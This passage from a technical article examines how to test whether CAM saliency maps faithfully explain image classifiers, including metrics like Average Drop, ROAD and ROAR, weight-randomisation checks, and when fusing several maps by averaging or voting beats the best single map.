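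Dekdegue and colleagues built Fusion-CAM on the idea that agreement between maps suggests reliability. It keeps the higher value where its two component maps are similar and takes a softer average where they differ. This is reasonable if the methods measure the same quantity and make independent errors, but related methods may not meet either condition. On the MobileNetV2 network, *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) found an average difference of 4 × 10⁻⁸ between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps with values from 0 to 1. A gap that small is typical of rounding error between two methods that reduce to the same formula, as these do on many popular networks. On those networks, their agreement adds no evidence beyond what one map provides.

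## How can a map's faithfulness be tested?

Agreement between maps is weak evidence that they are faithful, so each map has to be checked against the model. Annotations of where the object is can't provide this check. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water and scores badly on localisation. Measuring faithfulness requires changing the image or the model, running the model again and seeing whether the result fits the map.

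There is no known correct explanation to check a map against. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* that producing one would require already knowing how the model works, which is what people want to learn from explanations.

### Scores that use annotations

The pointing game uses only the map's highest pixel. It counts a hit, as the overview *xAI-CV* (2025) describes, when that pixel falls inside the annotated box, and the score is the percentage of images with a hit. It rewards a well-placed peak and ignores the rest of the map. Two other scores use the whole map:

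energy = (sum of map values inside the annotation) / (sum of all map values)

lift = energy / (share of the image that the annotation covers)

Energy is the share of a map's heat that falls inside the object's outline. Lift divides that share by the share expected by chance, which is the fraction of the image inside the outline, so a constant map always has a lift of exactly 1. Suppose the boat fills 20% of the photograph, and the faithful map puts 10% of its heat there and 90% on the water. That map fails the pointing game, and its lift is 0.10/0.20 = 0.5, half that of a constant map, which contains no information.

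Energy alone is hard to compare across datasets. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that Grad-CAM put a median of 3.4% of its energy inside the tumour on brain scans, and 71.2% inside the object on everyday photographs. The lifts were 1.65 and 1.53, so the two results are about equally far from chance. But lift has a ceiling that depends on the object's size. The objects in those photographs covered 44.4% of the image on average, and even a perfect map of an object that size can't have a lift above 1/0.444, or about 2.25.

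The boat problem may have a medical counterpart in the same data. Gliomas and meningiomas, two kinds of brain tumour, were similar in size, but Grad-CAM's median lift was 1.30 on gliomas and 3.01 on meningiomas. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the classifier recognises gliomas partly by changes in the surrounding tissue, which lies outside the annotation. This is plausible because gliomas have blurred margins, but a map that was wrong about gliomas would produce the same low lift.

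### Average Drop and Average Increase

The other scores dispense with annotations. For one image, let y be the model's score for the class on the full image and o the masked score, which is its score when the image is multiplied by the map. Poppi and colleagues give the definitions as

drop = 100 × max(0, y − o) / y

increase = 100 if o > y, and 0 otherwise

Average Drop and Average Increase are the means of these numbers over all images. If the model gives "boat" 0.80 on the full photograph and 0.60 on the masked one, the drop is 100 × 0.20/0.80 = 25%. If a second photograph goes from 0.80 to 0.88, its drop is 0 and it counts as an increase. Over the two images, Average Drop is 12.5% and Average Increase is 50%. The gain on the second image does not offset the loss on the first, because the formula sets negative drops to zero.

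Both scores reward a map for leaving enough visible to sustain the prediction. Neither takes anything off for showing too much.

### Insertion, deletion and ROAD

Deletion removes pixels from the full image in the map's order of importance and records how the class score falls. Insertion adds pixels to a blank or blurred image in the same order and records how the score rises. Each test's result is the area under its score curve. A low deletion area suggests that the map ranks the pixels the model needs first, while a high insertion area suggests that the top-ranked pixels are enough on their own to produce a high class score.

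The dog classifier from the previous section can show how these differ if we add a collar as a third patch. Either the face or the tail adds 0.6 to the score, and having both adds no more than that. The collar adds another 0.3. One map ranks the patches in the order face, collar, tail, and another ranks them collar, face, tail.

| | Start | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
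| Deletion, face first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Deletion, collar first | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Insertion, face first | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Insertion, collar first | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

The collar-first map scores better on deletion and the face-first map scores better on insertion, even without noise or error. This happens because removing the face doesn't lower the class score while the tail is visible, but the face alone gives a higher score than the collar alone.

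ROAD, which Rong, Leemann and colleagues introduced in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), removes pixels in both orders and fills the gaps from neighbouring pixels. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, turn it into one number per image:

ROAD = mean over k of (score without the k% least important pixels − score without the k% most important)

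k is set to 20, 40, 60 and 80. The score is high if a map identifies both what matters and what doesn't. With one and then two patches removed, the score is 0 for both dog maps, so it can't distinguish between them.

These three scores depend only on the order of the pixels. Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value in a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of one eighth, which turns 0.1 into 0.75 and brightens most of the picture. The ROAD score stayed at 0.71 because the order of the pixels didn't change.

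### Infidelity and faithfulness correlation

Two further scores use the map's values. Infidelity comes from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019). It draws a random perturbation I, subtracts it from the image x, and compares the change that the map φ predicts with the change in the model's score f:

infidelity = mean of ( Σᵢ φᵢ Iᵢ − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )²

Lower infidelity is better, and a map scores well when its values are right in absolute size. Suppose a map gives each of the three dog patches 0.3, and the perturbations hide one patch at a time. The map predicts a fall of 0.3 every time, but the actual falls are 0, 0 and 0.3. The squared gaps are 0.09, 0.09 and 0, so infidelity, their mean, is 0.06. If software rescales the map so that its peak is 1, as it does with most CAMs, infidelity rises to 0.83 although the picture is the same.

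Faithfulness correlation avoids this dependence on scale. It removes many random sets of pixels and correlates two lists: the sum of the map's values over each set, and the fall in the class score when that set is gone. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, write it as

faithfulness correlation = corr( Σ φᵢ over the set, f(x) − f(x without the set) )

The score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when a map gets the proportions right across the whole image, including among pixels that matter little.

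### A map that explains nothing

Poppi and colleagues showed in 2021 how badly the masking scores can mislead. They built a map called Fake-CAM, which is 1 everywhere except in the top-left corner, where it is 0. It is the same for every image, class and model. They then scored it beside real methods on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. These are the results on VGG-16, in percent:

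| Map | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher) | Deletion (lower) | Insertion (higher) | ADCC (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 32.87 | 35.70 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 11.12 | 19.56 | 53.52 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 | 8.82 | 36.60 | 75.65 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 9.52 | 47.00 | 81.66 |

Fake-CAM's Average Drop of 0.15% is much better than Score-CAM's 26.13%, and it had the lowest Average Drop on all six networks in the study. Poppi and colleagues write that Fake-CAM also had the best Average Increase on all six, but Score-CAM is ahead on two in their figures.

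Raising any value in a map brightens that part of the masked image, and a more complete image usually gives a score closer to the original. The surest way to get a low Average Drop is therefore to use a map that hides nothing. The same bias favours the wider of two maps even when neither was designed to exploit the metric, so a fused map that covers everything its components cover may score better than they do for this reason alone.

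The trick fails under deletion, because nearly all of Fake-CAM's pixels are tied and the order of removal is arbitrary. Insertion is less reliable. On VGG-16, an arbitrary order scored 35.70% and Grad-CAM only 19.56%, although Grad-CAM scored higher on the other five networks. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) reports a similar weakness in image segmentation, where insertion tended to favour broader maps, and does not rank methods by insertion alone.

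The last column of the table is the replacement that Poppi and colleagues proposed, Average DCC or ADCC. It is the harmonic mean of three quantities:

ADCC = 3 / ( 1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − drop) )

Coherency is the correlation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, between a map and the map the same method produces for the masked image. Complexity is the map's average value, so a map that is 1 everywhere has a complexity of 1. For Score-CAM on VGG-16, the three terms under the fractions are 0.94, 0.80 and 0.74, and their harmonic mean is 0.82. Fake-CAM's middle term is almost zero, and a single term near zero brings the harmonic mean near zero.

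Domeniconi and colleagues also found a decoy map that scores well on ADCC. It is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. The decoy never changes, so its coherency is perfect, and its complexity is a moderate 0.5. If halving the brightness lowers the model's confidence by 10%, ADCC is 3/(1 + 2 + 1.11), or 73%, well above Grad-CAM's score on VGG-16. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the decoy's ADCC was comparable with that of real methods, but its ROAD score was low. They therefore propose ARCC, which replaces Average Drop in ADCC with ROAD.

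Both composites favor small maps, but a model may well use a large part of an image. For example, a faithful map of the boat classifier covers half the photograph, so the composites penalize it for complexity.

Researchers still use Average Drop and Average Increase despite the criticism. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports both for a new method, while Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues deliberately left them out.

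### Images unlike the training data

A more serious problem with removal tests is that they produce images unlike any in the training data, such as a photograph with a black hole in it. If the score falls, the model may have lost its evidence, or it may be reacting to a strange image. Cai and colleagues trace this out-of-distribution objection to Hooker and co-workers, who proposed a remedy called ROAR (Remove and Retrain) in 2019. ROAR deletes the top-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset, trains a new model on the damaged images, and measures its accuracy. The new model has been trained on images with holes, so a fall in accuracy should mean that information has been lost.

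Many popular methods did no better than random rankings on this test, but the fault may lie more with the test than with the methods. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) objects that retraining changes the model being explained. In the case of the boat classifier, a faithful map ranks the water first, ROAR deletes the water, and the retrained model learns to recognise hulls instead. Its accuracy stays high, so the faithful map fails the test.

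Cai and colleagues identify another way ROAR leaks information about the class. It deletes pixels from the highest value down, so pixels with strongly negative values survive, and these often carry class information that a new model can use. They prefer to keep the top-ranked pixels and delete the others. In the boat example, the water stays and the model can still classify the image, so the faithful map passes. They also replace full retraining with fine-tuning. The lightest version leaves the features unchanged and adjusts only the classification head, the final part of the network, which turns features into class scores. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs, this was 100 times faster than retraining from scratch.

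Rong and colleagues found that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. If the pixels removed from a picture of a boat form the shape of a boat, a retrained model can identify the class from the outline. They trained a network on the masks alone, without any image content, for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

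To make the holes hard to see, ROAD replaces each removed pixel with a weighted mean of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. Where neighbours are also missing, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise.

The method of filling in removed pixels greatly affected the results. Eight attribution methods were ranked twice, first by removing the most important pixels first and then by removing the least important first. Without retraining, the rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.01 with a fixed filling colour and 0.58 with neighbour-based filling. Neighbour-based filling also made retraining almost unnecessary, since rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84 for one removal order and 0.94 for the other. Testing one method took 33 seconds, compared with over an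 hour for ROAR. However, the eight methods were all variants of Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, so none of these results were measured on CAMs.

Neighbour-based filling works poorly when a CAM removes one large block, because the pixels in the middle have no original neighbours and the result is a smooth smear that is also unlike a photograph. Cai and colleagues add that many methods define importance relative to a particular baseline, so a test with a different filling may be unfair to them. Generative inpainting, which *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) reviews, fills the hole with plausible new content, but the tester loses exact control over what goes in. The cleanest filling is available only in special cases. For detectors of manipulated pictures, *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) notes that one can put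 back the pixels of a matching source image.

### How the set-up changes the verdict: breast MRI

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested how much these choices matter. They used a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and exchanges information between them through a mechanism called attention. It sorted breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. Of the 1,022 scans of single breasts, 116 were used for testing, and the model classified 57% of these correctly. They compared seven explanation methods, removing patches in steps of 5% in four ways. Two filled the patches with values far outside the normal range, one "black" and one "white", and a third used the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, made the transformer leave the patches out of its computation.

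The table gives the deletion areas for three of the methods and for a random order. Lower is better.

| | Black | White | Scan's minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

HiResCAM looks no better than chance with black filling, but clearly beats chance with attention masking. Black patches seem to ruin the prediction wherever they are, so a good ranking makes little difference. Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the top two methods swap places when the filling changes, but those differences are smaller than their confidence intervals. The filling mainly affected whether the test could distinguish a method from chance. Attention masking looks like the best choice here, but it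 works only on transformers, and most CAM research concerns convolutional networks.

The choice of class made a larger difference. Grad-CAM explains one class, but attention maps are the same for every class, so Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient-based map over the three classes to compare them fairly. Under attention masking, this raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 of a random order, while HiResCAM's rose only from 0.417 to 0.421. Grad-CAM therefore scored better than HiResCAM on single-class maps but worse on averaged ones. The averaged maps also used absolute gradients, whereas the originals kept only positive evidence, so the averaging may not account for the whole change.

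The length of the test also mattered a little. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied at 0.336 over the full curve, but Rollout was ahead over the first 30% of removals, 0.110 to 0.117.

Poolpol and colleagues name granularity, the size of the removed pieces, as another sensitive choice, but they did not vary it. The dog example shows why it could matter. Removing the face and tail as one piece causes a drop of 0.6, but if they are separate pieces, removing the first causes no drop.

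### Randomising the model's weights

Another way to test a map is to change the model instead of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map which depends on what a model has learned must change when that learning is removed. Their weight randomisation test draws a map for the trained network, then replaces the weights of the top layer with random numbers and draws the map again. It continues down the network one layer at a time, measuring how similar each new map is to the original.

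This is the test that Grad-CAM passed and Guided Grad-CAM failed. The plain gradient's maps also changed, while those of Guided Backpropagation did not, no matter how much of the network was randomised. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its training images. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed this test too, since their maps changed. Methods that fail behave rather like an edge detector, a simple filter that traces sharp transitions in a picture. An edge detector uses no model, yet its output looks convincing to someone who expects to see the object.

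The result can depend on the measure of similarity. For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation fell to zero almost at once when it included the signs of the values, but stayed high without them, and the outline of a bird remained visible in the map. Grad-CAM passed less clearly than its reputation suggests. By SSIM, a measure of structural similarity between images, its ImageNet maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

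Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran the test in 2026 on 60 brain scans with five random draws. The numbers are the size of the rank correlation with the original map, so a lower number means the map changed more.

| Method | Classifier head only | Down to a middle block | Down to a shallow block |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.265 | 0.276 | 0.304 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 | 0.278 | 0.302 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.487 | 0.275 | 0.285 |
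| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 | 0.355 | 0.364 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.387 |

With a random head, the network can no longer classify anything, yet Eigen-CAM's map is identical and LayerCAM's is nearly so. Eigen-CAM's map cannot change because the method never uses the head. LayerCAM uses the head through the gradients but discards the negative ones, so channels can only add to one another. Whichever channels the random head weights most, their sum is probably bright wherever the network responds strongly. Grad-CAM++ also discards negative gradients and comes next in the table.

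LayerCAM had the best pointing-game result among the existing methods on these scans, 30.7% compared with 19.9% for Grad-CAM. A map can evidently find tumours even if it hardly depends on the classification. If a fused map includes LayerCAM or Eigen-CAM, part of it would look much the same with a random classifier head.

The test can rule out a map as an explanation of the class decision, but it can't confirm that a map is one. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls passing the test a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. A program that generated random noise, using the network's weights as the seed, would pass perfectly. Small differences among the methods that pass also mean little, because at the deeper stages the results varied more between random draws than between most of the gradient-based methods.

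### Do the scores agree with one another?

Faithfulness scores often disagree. Sarpong and Commey recount that Tomsett and co-workers found only weak correlations between popular scores, and that the method ranked highest on one score often ranked lowest on another. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion also rank methods differently.

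*DocXEval* (2026) found a more orderly pattern in models that read documents, where five scores, including faithfulness correlation and several based on removal, ranked explanation methods similarly. Infidelity was unrelated to the other scores, possibly because it is sensitive to the scale of the map. If CAMs behave similarly, a fused map's win on all five related scores should count as closer to one test result than to five.

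Better measurement would not remove all of the disagreement. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that for any two of three faithfulness scores, there is a model and a pair of explanations that the two scores rank in opposite order. The three scores are infidelity; sufficiency, which measures how well the prediction survives on the selected features alone; and comprehensiveness, which measures how far the prediction falls without those features. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete specification. Whoever runs the test has to decide what the explanation is taken to mean, which changes to the image are relevant to that meaning and how to combine the results, and has to justify those decisions by the purpose of the explanation.

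Guo and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that a single explanation can be optimal on ten faithfulness scores at once. Their theorem assumes that there is an explanation whose values, added up over any set of patches, put all possible removals in the right order. No such explanation exists for the dog classifier. Removing the collar lowers the classifier's output by 0.3 and removing the tail doesn't change it, so the collar must have the higher value. But removing the face and tail lowers the output by 0.6, while removing the face and collar lowers it by 0.3, so the tail must have the higher value. This conflict can arise whenever a model has two pieces of evidence that can stand in for each other. Guo and colleagues also define infidelity as a correlation, whereas the original measure is a squared error.

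A map with a good score may not be useful either. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that deletion, insertion and a fidelity score were all poor predictors of a measure of how much attribution maps help in practice. One can also search for the map that maximises a score, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does with insertion and deletion.

### Planted evidence

The most direct check is to create images for which the right answer is known. Domeniconi and colleagues pasted small circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, onto crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The backgrounds came from the same pool for all six classes, so only the shape could reveal the class. Four networks learned the task to about 99% accuracy. The researchers then drew maps with ten methods, five of them CAMs, and measured how closely each map matched the true shape.

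This made it possible to grade the scores themselves. Average Drop had the weakest correlation with the true quality of the maps, and ARCC had the strongest. The order was similar on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds, except that ROAD and ARCC were about level. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) explains that in benchmarks of this kind, the experimenter changes one part of the bird, such as the beak or a wing, and observes how the model's prediction changes. Each part's importance is therefore based on the model's own behaviour.

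The shapes benchmark makes a stronger assumption, that the network uses the whole shape. A network could tell a circle from a triangle by a short stretch of edge, and a faithful map would then highlight only that stretch and score lower for missing the rest. The benchmark rules out reliance on the background, but within the shape it still measures localisation rather than faithfulness. It also suits ARCC, which favours small maps, because the planted objects are small.

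*XAI-Units* (2025) raises the more general worry that a trained model may not use evidence planted in the data as planned, so it also builds the model by hand. *ShapBPT* (2026) similarly uses an artificial "model" whose score is the fraction of the object's pixels that are visible, so every pixel of the object has a known and equal importance. However, this function has no feature maps, so it can't be used to test a CAM.

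## When is an average of several maps better than its parts?

The simplest way to fuse several maps is to average them pixel by pixel, which needs no annotations or further runs of the model. This method is still in use. *Explainability of CNN Based Classification Models for Acoustic Signal* (2025), for example, gives Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT maps a fusion weight of 0.5 each. But equal weights give the maps equal influence only if the maps are on the same scale.

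### Putting the maps on one scale

Saliency methods produce numbers in different units. RISE gives values between 0 and 1, SmoothGrad gives gradients that are often close to zero, and PolyCAM, a CAM method that combines several layers, can give any positive number. When Mahlau and Nolde (2022), in *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques*, averaged such maps without rescaling them, the result looked like the PolyCAM map. They compared four ways to normalise a map e first:

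min-max: (e − minimum of e) / (maximum of e − minimum of e)

z-score: (e − mean of e) / (standard deviation of e)

l1: e / (sum of the absolute values in e)

l2: e / (square root of the sum of the squares in e)

Each formula effectively sets the fusion weights, because dividing a map by a number before averaging is the same as giving it a smaller weight. The subtraction in the first two formulas only adds a constant to the average, so it doesn't affect which pixels rank highest.

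The four-pixel maps M = (4, 2, 0, 40) and N = (0, 1, 2, 1) rank their first three pixels in opposite orders, and M's fourth pixel is an outlier. Min-max normalisation turns M into (0.10, 0.05, 0, 1) and N into (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5). The outlier compresses the rest of M into a tenth of the range, so the average ranks the first three pixels in the same order as N. If M's fourth pixel had been 4, M would have become (1, 0.5, 0, 1), and the average would have been 0.5 at each of the first three pixels.

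| Average of M and N after | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 20.50 |
| Min-max | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Z-score | −0.93 | −0.29 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| l1 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| l2 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Replacing values by ranks | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.50 | 3.25 |

The z-score, l1 and l2 formulas don't solve the problem for M, because the outlier is a quarter of the whole map. They do better on larger grids. Suppose the cells of a 14 by 14 map are spread evenly over the values 0, 2 and 4, and one cell rises to 40. The range grows tenfold, but the standard deviation only about doubles, so the z-score shrinks the rest of the map far less than min-max does. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) compares four scalings on genetic data, including ranks. Ranks are immune to outliers, but they discard how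 much stronger one pixel is than the next.

The average follows M without normalisation and N with any of the four formulas. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk models, warns of this, calling the average of two conflicting rankings "an artefact of the normalisation". A user can check for it by changing the normalisation and seeing whether the fused map changes.

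In Mahlau and Nolde's tests, min-max gave the best insertion score and l1 and l2 gave the best deletion scores, with the z-score close behind on both. They chose the z-score as the best compromise. They also noted that min-max gives more influence to maps with many high values, such as those from Grad-CAM and RISE. Since insertion can favour broad maps, min-max's insertion result is weak evidence that it makes the average more faithful.

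### The error of an average

Suppose that a pixel has a true importance t, and that the component maps give it the values e₁, e₂ and so on. Their fusion weights w₁, w₂ and so on are not negative and add up to 1, and the weighted average is ē = Σ wⱼeⱼ. Each map's error splits into two parts, its distance from the average and the average's distance from the truth:

eⱼ − t = (eⱼ − ē) + (ē − t)

Squaring both sides and taking the weighted mean over the maps gives

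Σ wⱼ(eⱼ − t)² = Σ wⱼ(eⱼ − ē)² + (ē − t)² + 2(ē − t) Σ wⱼ(eⱼ − ē)

The last sum is zero, because deviations from an average cancel out. What remains can be rearranged as

(ē − t)² = Σ wⱼ(eⱼ − t)² − Σ wⱼ(eⱼ − ē)²

The squared error of the average equals the mean squared error of the parts minus their variance around the average. Summing over all pixels gives the same result for whole maps. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived this identity for groups of neural networks that predict a number. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, applied it to saliency maps.

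Here is the formula at work on a pixel whose true value is 1:

| Two maps give | Mean squared error of the parts | Spread | Average | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 1.4 and 1.8 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 1.6 | 0.36 |

In the first row, the maps' errors are opposite and cancel. In the second, the maps agree, so averaging gains nothing. In the third, both maps are too high, and the average has a larger error (0.36) than the better map (0.16).

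The spread can't be negative, so the average is never worse than the typical component. But the average can easily be worse than the best component, and it can't remove an error that all the components share. Krogh and Vedelsby also note that a large spread means the typical error is large. The error can still be large when the spread is small, as the second row shows.

### What it takes to beat the best component

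For two maps with equal weights, the condition for beating the better one follows from the same algebra. Let r be the size of the worse map's error divided by that of the better map's error. Let ρ measure how similar the two errors are across the pixels, from −1 for exactly opposite to 1 for the same pattern. The average beats the better map if

r² + 2ρr < 3

If the two maps' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), their average is better than the better map alone as long as the worse map has less than three times the better map's squared error. This limit falls to 1.7 times when ρ is 0.5. When ρ is 1, adding the worse map never helps.

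Adding more maps has diminishing returns for the same reason. If all the maps are equally good and each pair of errors has a similarity of 0.5, averaging seven maps leaves 57% of the squared error, and adding more can never bring it below 50%. The errors of closely related CAM methods may well be more similar than that. At the last layer of a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM produce the same map, so an equal average of these three and Score-CAM gives Grad-CAM's map three quarters of the weight.

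The more basic problem is that the formula holds for any value of t, so it can't show that a true importance exists or that all the methods estimate it. For example, four methods rated the dog's face at 0, 0, 1 and 0.5. If the question is how far the score falls without the face, the exact answer is 0, and the average of 0.375 has a squared error of 0.14. This is lower than the methods' mean squared error of 0.31, as it must be under the formula, but the average is still wrong, while two of the methods gave the exact answer.

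Rieger and Hansen call the spread "epistemic uncertainty", meaning uncertainty from a lack of knowledge. The dog example has no such uncertainty, because every value is exact. Sarpong and Commey therefore advise checking that the methods explain the same output at the same level of detail before drawing conclusions from their disagreement.

Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, found a way to do without a true map. Their Theorem 4.2 replaces the error by any quality score that is the mean squared gap between a linear function of the map and some target. Infidelity is such a score, and its target is the actual change in the model's score under a perturbation. For maps φⱼ, their weighted average φ̄ and random perturbations I,

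infidelity of φ̄ = Σ wⱼ (infidelity of φⱼ) − mean of Σ wⱼ ( I · (φⱼ − φ̄) )²

Here I · φ is the sum of the products of I and φ over all pixels. The target is now measurable on the model. The theorem doesn't cover rank-based scores such as insertion, deletion and ROAD, and it no longer applies if software rescales the fused map after averaging.

### The average in practice

Decker and colleagues' measurements match the theory. On a ResNet18, seven methods had a mean infidelity of 3.19 (lower is better), and the plain average of their maps scored 2.928. The best single method, SmoothGrad, scored 2.916, and Grad-CAM scored 2.922. On all five networks, the averaged map had lower infidelity than the typical method but higher infidelity than the best one.

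In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (Xu, Anguita and colleagues, 2026), the plain average of ten methods, none of them a CAM method, also did worse than the best single method. On a masking test where lower is better, the average scored 0.37 and the best single method 0.34 on ImageNet. On images of skin lesions, the scores were 0.57 and 0.52.

Xu and colleagues also tried voting rules such as the Borda count, which gives each image patch points for its rank in each map and adds them up. On ImageNet, the Borda count scored 0.35 with all ten maps and 0.31 with only the top maps (lower is better). They chose how many maps to keep so that the maps' distances from the consensus fitted an assumed pattern of errors. Other voting rules improved similarly. Dropping the weak maps may account for much of the gain, but the paper doesn't report a plain average of the selected maps, which would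 help test this. On a second masking score, where lower is also better, the best single map beat all the voting rules, at 0.34 against 0.37 or more.

Rieger and Hansen's results from 2019 are more favourable. They scaled the maps from five methods so that each added up to 1, averaged them, and tested the average on five ImageNet networks. The test removed superpixels in order of importance and measured how quickly the model's output fell, with higher scores for faster falls. On a ResNet101, the average scored 81.1 and the best single method 77.8. The average also scored highest on three other networks, and on the fifth, a ResNet50, it tied with Guided Backpropagation at 80.9. In a different test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the average did about as well as the best single methods.

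These scores probably overstate how faithful the average is. One of its five components, Guided Backpropagation, failed the weight randomisation test but still had the highest score of any single method on the ResNet50. A removal test that ranks this method first can't show that an average containing it describes the model better.

### Rules that use the disagreement

Unlike other rules, the mean treats a pixel the same way whether the maps agree or conflict on it. The median takes the middle value, so one stray map has little effect. A low percentile, such as the lower quartile, is high only if most of the maps have high values at that pixel. The minimum is high only if all of them do, while the maximum is high if any one does.

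Rieger and Hansen proposed dividing by the spread:

fused value = mean / (σ + ε)

where σ is the standard deviation of the maps' values at that pixel and ε is a constant that prevents division by very small numbers. Mahlau and Nolde instead subtract half the standard deviation from the mean. They adapted this rule from Bayesian optimisation, a search technique that usually adds a multiple of the standard deviation in order to explore uncertain options.

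The table applies these rules to two pixels, each rated by four maps, with ε = 0.1.

| Rule | Pixel rated 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 | Pixel rated 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Median | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Maximum | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Lower quartile | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Mean minus half the standard deviation | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Mean divided by the spread | 3.5 | 1.5 |

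The first three rules rank the disputed pixel higher, and the other four rank it lower. The right order depends on why the fourth map differs. The median is sensible if that map is bad, but a more cautious rule is better if the two ratings of 0.9 come from near-duplicate methods.

Penalising disagreement can also hide real evidence. The four ratings of the dog's face have a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.41, so subtracting half the standard deviation lowers the face's rating to 0.17, even though the face alone produces the model's full score.

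In Rieger and Hansen's experiments, dividing by the spread hardly changed the scores, adding at most 0.5 points to those of the mean. This is probably because they set ε to ten times the average standard deviation. A pixel with twice the usual disagreement is then divided by 12 times that average instead of 11, which dims it by only 8%.

### An ensemble that learns which maps to trust

Borisov, Meier and colleagues (2021), in *A Robust Unsupervised Ensemble of Feature-Based Explanations using Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, learn the weights from the maps themselves. A restricted Boltzmann machine is a small network that models how a set of visible values depends on hidden ones. Theirs has one visible unit for each component map and a single hidden unit, which stands for whether the pixel is truly important. Training adjusts the connections until the machine reproduces the pattern of values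 in the maps. The fused value is then the probability that the hidden unit is on:

P(important) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ wⱼeⱼ)))

Here b is a learned constant and wⱼ is the learned weight of map j. This probability increases with the weighted sum inside it. If one machine is used for the whole image, it therefore ranks the pixels in the same order as a weighted sum of the maps, and insertion and deletion give both the same scores.

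The theory behind the method assumes that the maps' errors are independent once the true importance is known. Maps from related methods violate this assumption, and the machine may then treat their shared errors as true importance. Borisov and colleagues expect such violations to do little harm in practice.

A second problem is that either state of the machine's hidden unit can stand for "important", so the map may come out inverted. One remedy compares the map's most and least important pixels with those of the mean map and inverts the map if they disagree. Another keeps whichever version gets the better test score, which gives this remedy an advantage on that test.

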